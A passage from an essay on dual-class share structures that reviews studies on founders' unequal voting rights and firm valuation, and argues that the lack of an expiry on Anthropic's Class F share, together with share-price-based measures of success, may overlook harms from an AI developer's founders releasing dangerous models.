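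Unequal votes may not have caused these returns. Investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights from a founder whose company already looks exceptional, so the better companies may have been the ones able to demand unequal votes. Three years is also a short period in the life of a company.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared companies whose shares carry unequal votes with similar companies with equal votes. The companies with unequal votes had higher valuations when they listed, but on average lost this premium within six to nine years. This may be because a founder's vision is most valuable early on, while being unable to replace the founder becomes more harmful later.

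These findings support setting an expiry date for founders' votes, and Anthropic's Class F share has none. But even a seven-year limit might be too long for an AI developer if its founders could make an irreversible mistake before their votes expire.

The studies also measure success by the share price, which leaves out most of the harm to people who own no shares. Suppose two founders have equal voting power, and one releases a dangerous model early while the other waits. If the early release brings in more customers and the damage falls on outsiders, the reckless founder's company will look better in the data.
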